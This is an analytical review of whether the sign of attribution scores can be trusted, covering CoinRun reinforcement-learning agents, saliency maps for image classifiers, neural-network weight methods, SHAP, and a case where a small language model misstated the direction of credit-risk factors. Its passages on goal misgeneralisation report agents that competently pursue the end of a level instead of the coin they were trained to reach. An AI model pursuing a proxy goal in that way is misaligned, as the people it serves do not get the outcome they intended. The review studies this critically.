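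These results are strong evidence that the patterns detect the named objects and that the agent uses them to avoid collisions, but weaker evidence about the signs of the patterns' contributions. Those signs were for the critic, while failure rates depend on the actor's choices, and the edit affected both the actor and the critic. An actor could use the buzzsaw pattern to steer even if the critic gave it no weight. A direct test would run the critic on frames that contain a buzzsaw, before and after the edit, and check whether removing the pattern raises the predicted value.

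### What a negative attribution to an obstacle means

In CoinRun, an agent that touches a buzzsaw loses its chance of getting the coin but receives no other penalty. A negative attribution to a buzzsaw therefore means that its activations lower the critic's estimate of future reward compared with the baseline. It doesn't show that the agent would avoid buzzsaws even when no reward was at stake.

The minus sign also does not show why the estimate is lower. The buzzsaw might kill the agent, or it might only slow it down. A delay lowers the estimate because of CoinRun's discount, under which a guaranteed success is worth about 0.90 if it is 100 steps away and 0.82 if it is 200 steps away. Buzzsaws could also be more common in levels that are difficult for other reasons, since a critic learns to predict reward and can use anything that correlates with low reward.

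A feature can lower the predicted value while helping the agent. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, calculate separate Shapley values for an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Behaviour is the probability of choosing an action, and the outcome is the agent's expected reward when it acts without access to some of the features. The prediction is an estimate of reward, such as a critic's.

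One example is a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent loses a point for each wrong guess. It guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is right, which leaves AB and BA. Its next guess has an even chance of being wrong, so its expected future reward is −0.5. If it had learned that neither letter was right, the code would have to be BB and its expected future reward would be 0.

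The clue therefore gets a large negative attribution for prediction, because it is worse news than the alternative. It gets large positive attributions for behaviour and outcome, because it narrows down the possible codes and the agent would do worse without it. Someone who saw only the prediction attribution might conclude that the agent would be better off without the clue.

Beechey and colleagues also show that an attribution of zero can be misleading. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, their agent draws from every position, so no square affects the predicted reward. The two opposing marks that force the agent to block therefore get zero attribution for predicted reward, even though they have the highest attributions for outcome.

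### Moving the coin

Positive attributions need the same caution. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that pursues the coin behaves the same as one that heads for the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the reward it trained on.

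Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by comparing its predictions on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic predicted a much higher value at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. It had learned to predict value from the end of the level, much as a network in Hilton and colleagues' example could predict it from the wall.

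The same researchers also ran Hilton and colleagues' published agent on levels with moved coins, and that agent also ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. Those levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which may have affected the result. Even so, a positive attribution to the coin in ordinary levels did not show that the agent would go after it.

Later experiments also found that agents tend to ignore a moved coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and reported that agents learned to follow the coin if its position varied within the last 20% of each training level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

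These results also limit what a negative attribution to an obstacle can show about an agent's goal. A buzzsaw is equally dangerous to an agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the end of the level, so both agents' critics could give it a negative attribution.

Even an accurate account of the critic may not predict what the agent does, because the critic helps to train the actor but doesn't choose the actions afterwards. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate typically peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, so an agent guided by the critic would have stayed there. Instead, the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

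Langosco and colleagues also started with signed maps, calculating the slope of the predicted value with respect to each pixel. Buzzsaws sometimes came out positive, and they reported that Hilton and colleagues had seen similar problems, so they interpreted only the absolute size of the slopes. The absolute values suggested that the end wall mattered more than the coin, but didn't show whether the coin mattered at all. Comparing images with and without a coin answered that question.

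Their difficulty with signs may come partly from their method. As in the gridworld, the slope at a single pixel doesn't show whether the whole object raises or lowers the prediction. Hilton and colleagues calculated contributions from a layer that detected objects, so their signs came closer to showing this, although they too were sometimes hard to explain.

### Signed value attributions since 2025

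A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of Hilton and colleagues' signed attributions or blinding experiments on CoinRun. Beechey and colleagues use the closest method, but their largest example is a version of Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 grid, with about 175,000 states. Beyond that size, exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute, because each added feature doubles the number of feature combinations.

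Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a faster method, FastSVERL. To explain a critic, they train one network to estimate the critic's prediction when some features are hidden, and a second to estimate every feature's Shapley value in any state. Both networks use squared errors in training, but the attributions are still signed.

A correction step could change the signs of small attributions. The estimates for a state may not add up to the correct total, so the method divides the discrepancy equally among the features. If 16 estimates add up to 0.16 too much, each one falls by 0.01, and an estimate of +0.005 becomes −0.005. A sign is therefore only meaningful if the attribution is large compared with this correction.

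Other recent work on CoinRun has returned to mapping where an agent looks. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared five agents using Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's score backwards through the network to the pixels. Pandev interpreted the maps as attention and measured how widely it spread and how fast it changed, but not which objects raised or lowered predicted value.

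The agents in that study trained on only 10 levels, which might have made signs hard to read in any case. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on 100 levels, two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of the patterns interpretable, depending on the agent and the judge. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70% to 96%. These judgments depended partly on whether the value attributions made sense, so an accurate but surprising sign could have counted against a pattern.

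## Heat maps for image classifiers

Langosco and colleagues took absolute values of pixel slopes, as researchers had done with image classifiers for years. A classifier gives each class, such as horse or zebra, a score, and a heat map for one class shows which pixels influenced that score. Unsigned maps have done well in tests of whether they find the pixels a network relies on. But those tests seldom check which class the pixels support, and some methods that drop negative values early produce almost the same map for every class.

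### How absolute values became the default

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They started with a linear model, where the score is S(I) = wᵀI + b for an image I and a list of weights w, one for each pixel. In such a model, they reasoned, the magnitude of a weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image it behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the slopes of the score with respect to each pixel. For a colour image, they defined the map as

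Mᵢⱼ = max over k of |w(i, j, k)|

where i and j give the pixel's position and k is the red, green or blue channel. The formula drops the sign of the slope, and also the channel it came from.

Neither mattered much for their purpose, which was to locate objects using a network trained only on image labels. They took the pixels with the top 5% of scores as samples of the object and those with the bottom 30% as samples of the background, then used a colour-segmentation algorithm to separate the two. In a 2013 localisation challenge on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was not limited to image labels.

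Maps of raw slopes look noisy because the slope at a pixel can change sharply when the image changes imperceptibly. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging the resulting maps. They concluded that whether to show a slope's sign depends on the dataset. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive slope means the pixel supports the class. On ImageNet, they found absolute values gave clearer pictures, although they judged this only by eye.

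Some software discards the sign of each slope by default. The saliency function in Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, returns absolute slopes unless the user sets `abs=False`. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the public code for SmoothGrad by default squares each slope before averaging, a step the original SmoothGrad paper does not describe.

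### Dark balls and white balls

Smilkov and colleagues suggested that one reason signs are unhelpful in photographs is that they depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. For example, a classifier might recognise a ball purely by contrast, with a score of (ball − background)², where brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The slope of this score with respect to the ball's brightness would be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background.

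| Image | Score | Slope for the ball | Slope for the background | Change in score if the ball fades into the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball 0.2, background 0.8 | 0.36 | −1.2 | +1.2 | −0.36 |
| Ball 0.8, background 0.2 | 0.36 | +1.2 | −1.2 | −0.36 |

The ball is evidence for the class in both images. The sign of the slope shows only whether lightening the ball would raise the score, which readers of the map rarely want to know. Taking the absolute value gives 1.2 for both images and removes the confusion.

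However, the last column has the same sign in both rows. Fading the ball into the background, which is an intervention, correctly shows that the ball supports the class. A contribution measured relative to the background's brightness would also be positive in both cases, at +0.36. The colour argument therefore gives good reason to distrust the sign of a pixel's slope, but not the sign of every score.

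The difficulty with contributions is choosing the baseline. Integrated gradients usually start from a black image and multiply each pixel's average slope by its brightness, so a black pixel always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that such a map would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognised the ball correctly.

### Retraining without the important pixels

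Hooker and colleagues provided better evidence than visual impressions with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the pixels that a method rates highly, retrains the network on the altered images, and measures how much its accuracy falls. Without retraining, accuracy could also fall because the network has never seen images with pixels missing. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but retraining it on images altered in the same way raised its accuracy to 63.53%.

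The researchers tested 18 methods on three datasets. For each method, they scored every pixel in the training and test images and replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They then trained five new networks from scratch on the altered images and averaged their accuracy. A good method should give the most informative pixels the highest scores, so replacing those pixels should cause the largest drop in accuracy.

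Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a method that discards negative signals) did no better than choosing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map. But squaring the gradients before averaging them did far better than random choice, as did VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients across noisy copies of the image.

The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. The table compares the three averages for two pixels in four noisy copies of an image.

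| Slopes in the four copies | SmoothGrad (mean) | Mean of squares | VarGrad (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary SmoothGrad misses a pixel whose slope keeps changing sign, because the positive and negative values cancel in the average. VarGrad measures how much the slope varies, so it gives no score to a pixel with a constant effect. Its good results suggest that a fluctuating slope is itself a sign that the network uses information at that pixel.

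ROAR does not test direction, though. Stripes are evidence for "zebra" and against "horse", and removing them makes the two harder to tell apart whichever class the heat map explains. A method that correctly gave the stripes a large negative score for "horse" would rank them last if it sorted by signed value, and it would do worse on ROAR as a result.

Retraining also means that the test uses a different network from the one the map explained. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are, so some of the differences between methods may be unrelated to accuracy.

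### Finding a planted trigger

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) avoided retraining for each method by building networks for which they knew the right answer. They added a trigger pattern, such as a watermark, to some training images and changed those images' labels to a target class. The trained network then predicted the target class whenever an image contained the trigger.

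To test a method, they used it to explain one of these wrong predictions. They then restored the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the trigger covered, to their values in the clean image. If the method had found the trigger, this would remove it and the attack would fail. They recorded how often the network still predicted the target class and what share of the trigger's pixels the method had found.

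Yang and colleagues compared signed and absolute scores for nine methods on three datasets: ImageNet, small images of everyday objects, and traffic signs. The three gradient-based methods, including plain gradients and SmoothGrad, consistently did better with absolute values. The four methods that add up slopes along a path, such as integrated gradients, depended less on absolute values, especially on datasets with darker images. Grad-CAM did about equally well either way once the researchers removed its final clipping step. They then used absolute values for gradient-based methods and signed values for the rest.

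These results fit the ball example. The gradient methods report slopes, whose signs depend on brightness. The path methods multiply slopes by the distance from a baseline, which brings them closer to reporting contributions. But the trigger always counts in favour of the target class, and the benchmark plants no evidence against that class, so it cannot test whether a method would confuse evidence for the class with evidence against it.

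### Maps that stay the same for every class

Some methods discard negative values partway through their calculation. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) showed that this can make a map almost independent of the class it is meant to explain, which is one reason to keep the sign.

Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each channel in a late layer, multiplies the channel's activations by that average, adds up the channels at each position, and only then sets negative totals to zero. Other methods remove the signs before adding. Grad-CAM++ sets negative gradients to zero, and FullGrad takes absolute values.

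The order matters when channels disagree. For example, suppose a network has one channel for body shape and one for stripes. In a photograph of a horse and a zebra, both animals activate the shape channel at 2, and only the zebra activates the stripe channel, also at 2. The slopes for "horse" are +1 for shape and −1 for stripes, while both slopes for "zebra" are +1.

| Rule | "Horse" map: horse, zebra | "Zebra" map: horse, zebra |
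|---|---|---|
| Add with signs, then clip | 2, 0 | 2, 4 |
| Clip negative slopes, then add | 2, 2 | 2, 4 |
| Take absolute values, then add | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |

If the signs are kept, the zebra's stripes cancel its horse-like shape, and only the horse lights up in the "horse" map. Clipping the slopes first makes both animals equally bright. Taking absolute values makes the zebra the brightest thing in the "horse" map, and the maps for the two classes become identical.

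Khakzar and colleagues measured this effect in VGG-16, a standard image network. For each photograph, they made one map for the highest-scoring class and one for the lowest-scoring class. The correlation between the two maps averaged 0.03 for Grad-CAM, 0.37 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.48 for FullGrad. When they changed Grad-CAM to take absolute values before adding, the correlation rose to 0.69 in the last layer and to between 0.94 and 0.99 in earlier layers.

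They also used the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest pixel in a map falls on an object of the right class. In photographs with several kinds of object, Grad-CAM succeeded 74.1% of the time. When they used the map for the top-scoring class to locate every object, the rate fell to 48.9%, as it should if the maps depend on the class. The version with absolute values scored 60.4% and 58.1% on the same two tests, so using the map for the right class made hardly any difference.

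Methods that pass a signal backwards through the network have a greater problem. Guided backpropagation works back from the class score towards the pixels, blocking negative signals at each rectified linear unit. Khakzar and colleagues compared it and two similar methods with versions that let negative signals through. The table shows the correlation between the maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes.

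| Method | Positive signals only | Both signs |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, compared with plain gradients | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| RectGrad, which passes on only strong signals | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.99 | 0.59 |

In the positive-only form of layer-wise relevance propagation, each unit divides its score among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so each layer mixes the scores further.

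Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its score to the unit directly below it and 30% to the other unit in that lower layer. An explanation of class A starts with all the score on the left unit, and an explanation of class B starts with all the score on the right unit.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.58 |
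| 5 | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 |

The gap between the two explanations shrinks by 60% at every layer, until the pattern that reaches the pixels is nearly the same for both classes. That pattern still depends on the image, which determines which units are active and how they share the score. Negative shares can prevent the gap from shrinking. If each unit passed on 120% and −20%, the shares would still add up to 100%, but the gap would grow by 40% at every layer.

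Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals rather than dividing up a fixed total, so this arithmetic does not apply to it exactly. But it also discards evidence against the class at every layer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites theoretical work suggesting that the method partly reconstructs the input image.

With the signs restored, the plain-gradient maps still had a correlation of 0.44, and Khakzar and colleagues found that for many images the maps looked much the same whichever class they explained.

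### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a map depends at all on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. A network with random weights can no longer classify images, so a map that explains the trained network should change.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation failed, producing the same maps however many layers the researchers scrambled. For integrated gradients, and for a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient, the result depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the pixel scores. When they used absolute values, the ranking of pixels stayed similar to the original, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they had scrambled several blocks of layers. When they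 kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

Both methods multiply a slope by a pixel value, which explains the difference. With a black baseline, a pixel of brightness 0.9 will usually get a larger score than one of brightness 0.1, even if the slopes are random, so the size of the scores partly reproduces the picture. Brightness is never negative, so the sign of a score comes entirely from the slope and changes with the weights.

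A second experiment gave a similar result. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Integrated gradients for these networks often had different signs from those for properly trained networks, but the shape of the digit or piece of clothing was still clear. An analyst looking only at the shape might have accepted the map as a sensible explanation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised.

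These experiments show that absolute values can hide the part of the score that depends most on the learned weights. They do not show that the original signs were correct, because random signs would also have zero correlation with a new set. The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed.

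### Adding a sign to an unsigned method

Two studies have compared an unsigned method with a signed version of itself, which isolates the effect of the sign. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, divide an image into an 11 × 11 grid, darken random combinations of regions by varying amounts, and record the class score each time. A region's total Sobol index is the share of the variation in the score that involves the region, either alone or in combination with others. It is a variance, so it has no sign. To add one, they cover each region on its own and check whether the score falls:

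signed score = Sobol index × sign[f(x) − f(x without the region)]

They tested both versions on the pointing game and on deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring pixels or words first and track how quickly the class score drops.

| Test | Network | Unsigned | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, Pascal VOC (%, higher is better) | VGG16 | 87.7 | 89.8 |
| | ResNet50 | 89.6 | 86.7 |
| Pointing game, MS COCO (%, higher is better) | VGG16 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
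| | ResNet50 | 57.3 | 57.5 |
| Deletion, ImageNet (lower is better) | ResNet50V2 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| | VGG16 | 0.109 | 0.114 |
| | EfficientNet | 0.104 | 0.147 |
| | MobileNetV2 | 0.107 | 0.141 |
| Word deletion, film reviews (lower is better) | BERT | 0.662 | 0.598 |
| | LSTM | 0.523 | 0.461 |

The signed version scored higher than the unsigned version in three of the four pointing games, though in two of them by less than one percentage point. On the harder Pascal VOC images, it scored 7.1 points higher with one network and 7.2 points lower with the other. Fel and colleagues recommend the unsigned version for photographs with only one kind of object and the signed version for photographs with several, because covering one object can change the score for another.

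That explains why a sign might not help on ImageNet, but not why it made the deletion scores worse. Most likely, the sign was often wrong. The sign came from covering one region at a time, which Fel and colleagues also tested as a separate method. On ImageNet, this method scored between 0.252 and 0.357, worse than removing pixels at random. On film reviews, where it involved deleting single words, it was the best method they tested, and the sign helped.

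Myana and colleagues also compared two versions of their squared-gradient method. In the default version, a pixel's share of the change in the class score at each step is never negative. The signed version multiplies that share by the sign of the pixel's slope at that step. The table gives the range across six networks on ImageNet photographs.

| Measure | Default | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object (higher is better) | 0.11 to 0.16 | 0.18 to 0.25 |
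| Pixels correctly marked as object or background (higher is better) | 0.60 to 0.71 | 0.49 to 0.53 |
| Confidence when restoring top pixels first (higher is better) | 0.41 to 0.73 | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| Confidence when deleting top pixels first (lower is better) | 0.33 to 0.56 | 0.70 to 0.80 |

Small changes to the image also altered the signed maps about 2 to 7 times as much on two of the networks and roughly 10 to 200 times as much on the others. A tiny change can move a slope from just above zero to just below it, which reverses the sign of the share.

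Myana and colleagues suggest that slopes on the object tend to keep the same sign along the path, while those on the background alternate and cancel out. This would explain why the signed maps overlap better with the object. However, the signed maps also classified fewer pixels correctly, which suggests that they covered more of the object partly by marking more of the image, including the background.

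This experiment uses the sign of a slope, which has the same weakness as the slope of the dark ball. The results are good evidence against adding slope signs to heat maps of photographs, but they provide little evidence about signed contributions in general.

### Networks with known signs

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the signs of a map with a known right answer, which none of these tests did. It used a network whose weights were set by hand. Each image contains patches of four colours on a dark grey background, and the network counts the pixels of each colour to find the most common one. Pixels of the winning colour should score +1, pixels of the other three colours −1, and background pixels 0.

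The negative scores exist only because the researchers explained the network's final probabilities. If red wins, a blue pixel has no effect on the raw score for red. It raises the score for blue, which lowers the probability of red because the probabilities must add up to 1. The correct sign can therefore depend on which network output the map explains.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well each map matched the right answer with an F₁ score, which combines how much of the attribution falls on the correct pixels with how many of those pixels it covers. A method needed at least 0.5 to pass. DeepSHAP, a fast way to approximate Shapley values in neural networks, passed when the researchers ignored the signs, but failed on both the positive and negative pixels when they checked them separately. It found the coloured patches but often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour.

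The choice of baseline may partly explain DeepSHAP's poor result. The researchers ran it from a black baseline, but the background had a brightness of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. Integrated gradients failed with the same black baseline, scattering positive and negative scores across the background, but passed when the baseline matched the background. Most people would not notice such a small difference in brightness, and nobody knows the correct baseline for a real photograph.

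Grad-CAM passed at finding the pixels that supported the winning colour, the only kind its clipped maps can show.

The same experiment casts doubt on tests that add or delete pixels, including those that Fel and Myana used. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by how well they found the positive pixels, and compared this ranking with the rankings from the deletion test. The correlation was 0.61, and it fell to 0.47 when they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. For the reverse test, which adds pixels to a blank image, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.02. The experiment used simple networks that count colours, so the figures may not apply to networks that recognise objects.

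An unsigned slope or variance can show where a network finds information, and the tests with retrained networks and planted triggers support this use. Finding out whether the information counts for or against a class requires a signed contribution measured from a suitable baseline, or an intervention such as covering the object and running the network again. In an ordinary photograph, the sign of a pixel's slope shows neither where the information is nor which way it counts, since it mostly shows whether making the pixel lighter or darker would raise the class score.

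Someone who has only unsigned maps from a classifier can still compare the maps for two classes. Smilkov and colleagues scaled both maps to the same range and subtracted one from the other to show which class each pixel matters more for. A reward model gives each response a single score, so it has no second class to use for this comparison.

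## A credit model whose explanation reversed the direction

A model that predicts whether a borrower will default also gives a single score, but its inputs are named quantities such as income and loan amount. That makes the sign of an attribution easier to interpret than it is for a pixel, because most people understand what it means for a higher income to lower the risk of default. In a 2026 case, however, a language model describing a credit model's attributions in prose named four factors and got the direction of three wrong. The argument over whether to keep the sign goes back to at least 2004, when ecologists were comparing signed and unsigned scores in tests.

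### Weights that cancel

Garson's algorithm estimates how important each input is to a small neural network by looking at the network's weights. It divides each hidden unit's influence on the output among the inputs, using absolute values throughout. If wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output, the score for input i is

Gᵢ = Σⱼ (|wⱼᵢ| / Σₖ |wⱼₖ|) × |vⱼ|

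*Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a study of plant biomass, uses this formula and divides each score by the total to get percentages. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* warns that such percentages don't show whether an input's effect is positive or negative.

The connection-weight method, which Olden and Jackson proposed, keeps the signs. It multiplies the two weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products:

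Cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ vⱼ

Suppose a network predicts the number of fish in a stream from temperature and rainfall, both measured relative to their averages. It has two hidden units, with output weights of +1 and −1.

| Input | Weight to unit 1 | Weight to unit 2 | Garson | Connection weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (T) | 2 | 2 | 67% | 0 |
| Rainfall (R) | 1 | −1 | 33% | +2 |

If the hidden units pass on their weighted sums unchanged, the output is (2T + R) − (2T − R) = 2R. Temperature has no effect because its two paths cancel, yet Garson's algorithm rates it twice as important as rainfall because it uses the absolute values of the weights. Swapping the two output weights would change the output to −2R and the connection weight for rainfall to −2, but Garson's percentages would stay the same.

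Olden, Joy and Death (2004) compared such methods in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, using simulated data where they knew how much each variable mattered. They found that connection weights estimated importance most accurately. *Estimating How Sounds Modulate Orientation Representation in the Primary Visual Cortex* later adopted the method because of this result. The simulation tested importance, so it supports the method's signs only indirectly.

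Later papers are more cautious. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* uses connection weights because they preserve the sign, but notes that researchers don't consider any importance method for neural networks a gold standard. As an alternative, *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* proposes randomising each input in turn and measuring the effect on the network's predictive ability, which again gives a score without a direction. The choice of method may not matter for a ranking. In *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, connection weights and a modified Garson algorithm ranked the inputs in the same order.

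More basically, connection weights can also be misleading when the activation functions are nonlinear. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* explains that an analyst can read contributions directly from the combined weights when those functions are linear. With rectified linear units, the fish network's output would be max(0, 2T + R) − max(0, 2T − R). When rainfall is +1, raising temperature from 0 to 1 raises the output from 1 to 2. When rainfall is −1, the same change lowers the output from −1 to −2. Temperature now matters a good deal, but its connection weight of 0 hides two effects of opposite sign, just as the mean effect did for Reward C.

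### Why analysts average absolute SHAP values

Credit models are often collections of decision trees, which have no connection weights to multiply. Analysts usually explain them with SHAP, a method that estimates each feature's Shapley value for a single prediction. To rank features across a dataset, they average the absolute values. If φᵢⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j for applicant i, its overall importance is

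(1/n) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

Averaging the signed values would usually be useless. Suppose a model lowers the predicted chance of default by 0.2 percentage points for every extra $1,000 of income, and the average income is $60,000.

| Income | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 | $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value (percentage points) | +4 | +2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 2.4. A model that raised the risk by 0.2 points per $1,000 would give the same two numbers. In the Morris method, a mean near zero and a large absolute mean show that the effect changes direction from case to case. That inference doesn't hold for SHAP values, because they measure contributions relative to the average applicant. In any model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's SHAP values average to zero over the background data.

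The individual SHAP values still show the direction. Applicants with higher incomes have lower SHAP values for income, so a plot of SHAP value against income slopes downwards. An analyst who reports only the average absolute value loses the direction.

The ranking of features can also be unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly related, no ranking can at once reflect the model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their work concerns the order of the features, so it doesn't show how often the direction of a feature's influence would change.

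### From attributions to prose

Lenders often have to tell applicants why they were rejected, and few applicants could use a list of SHAP values. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system that computes attributions for a credit model and has a language model write them up as an explanation. They checked whether the explanation matched the attributions.

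They used a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications, 21.8% of which ended in default. Each application has eleven features, including the applicant's age, income and home ownership, the size and purpose of the loan, and the lender's grade for its quality. After converting categories into separate columns, they had 17 inputs.

The credit model combines four sets of decision trees with a neural network. A second, smaller network learns how much weight to give each of the five predictions. On 6,517 test applications, the combined model had an AUC of 0.9539, compared with 0.9396 for the best single model, a random forest. AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The practical gain was small. At the chosen cut-offs, the combined model missed 364 of the 1,422 defaults, six fewer than the random forest.

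Pratama and Tseng explained the combined model by computing SHAP values for 100 test applications and using LIME on 50. LIME generates many slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients of that linear model are the attributions. Pratama and Tseng put the two sets of scores on a common scale and averaged them.

The averaged scores went to phi-2, a small Microsoft language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompt contained the predicted probability, a risk band, the applicant's details and the four features with the largest scores. It also listed the five most important features overall and the three the credit model was most sensitive to. Phi-2 always output the most likely next word, so the same prompt would produce the same text.

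### Three reversed factors

The audited applicant was a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model predicted a 94% chance of default. Phi-2 generated an explanation that the risk was high because of the applicant's age, income and home ownership status, and that the purpose of the loan increased it further.

| Feature | Averaged score | Direction in the attributions | Direction in phi-2's text |
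|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.3297 | Raises risk | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Positive | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Owning a home | Positive | Raises risk | Not mentioned |
| Venture loan | −0.0720 | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.0569 | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.0092 | Lowers risk | Raises risk |

The text left out the loan amount, which had by far the largest score and is the obvious concern when someone borrows a full year's income. Of the four factors in the text, only home ownership had the right direction. The applicant rents, so the positive score for owning a home presumably means that not owning one raised the risk.

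At most two of phi-2's three errors can have contradicted a direction in the list of drivers it was given. Pratama and Tseng overstate this in one place, where they write that phi-2 reversed three of the four drivers, but they also report that age was not among the four. The prompt included the applicant's age but no score for it, so phi-2 had no sign to reverse when it got age wrong. The audit covers six features and the prompt had room for only four drivers, so at least one other feature was also missing from the list, possibly income.

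### Whether the prompt carried the signs

Pratama and Tseng describe the averaging step in two ways. In one passage, they write that it averages normalised magnitudes and discards the sign. Elsewhere, they write that phi-2 received signed scores. The prompt template in the appendix supports this, since it gives each driver a signed number and the words "increases" or "decreases" risk.

The paper's formula for the averaging doesn't settle the matter. It uses min–max normalisation, which normally rescales the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, so the averages could not be negative. Yet the audit lists three negative scores, so the system must have kept or restored the signs in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

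If the template is accurate, the prompt included the signs for the listed features, but the language model failed to use them correctly. The reversal therefore didn't come from an unsigned score. The prompt did not indicate how reliable each sign was.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that phi-2's prior beliefs about credit, such as that venture loans are speculative and high incomes are good, overrode the evidence. This could explain the error about the venture loan but not the one about income, because a belief that high incomes are good would have agreed with the negative score. A simpler possibility is that once phi-2 had stated that the risk was high, it presented every factor it mentioned as a reason for it. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for the risk level and the key factors together.

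They recommend automatically checking that every explanation names only drivers listed in the prompt, gives each one a direction that matches the sign of its score, and includes the top driver. If an explanation failed any check, the lender would send a standard template instead. The explanation in this case would have failed all three.

One case with one small model shows that this kind of error can happen even with a tightly restricted prompt, but not how often it happens. Pratama and Tseng point this out and propose scoring several hundred explanations to estimate the rate. A current language model might do far better.

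### What sign stability measures

Pratama and Tseng also measured how often each feature's SHAP value had its more common sign across the 100 applications they explained. They give figures for six features:

| Feature | Share of applications with the more common sign |
|---|---|
| Loan amount as a share of income | 0.79 |
| Venture loan | 0.79 |
| Loan grade | 0.76 |
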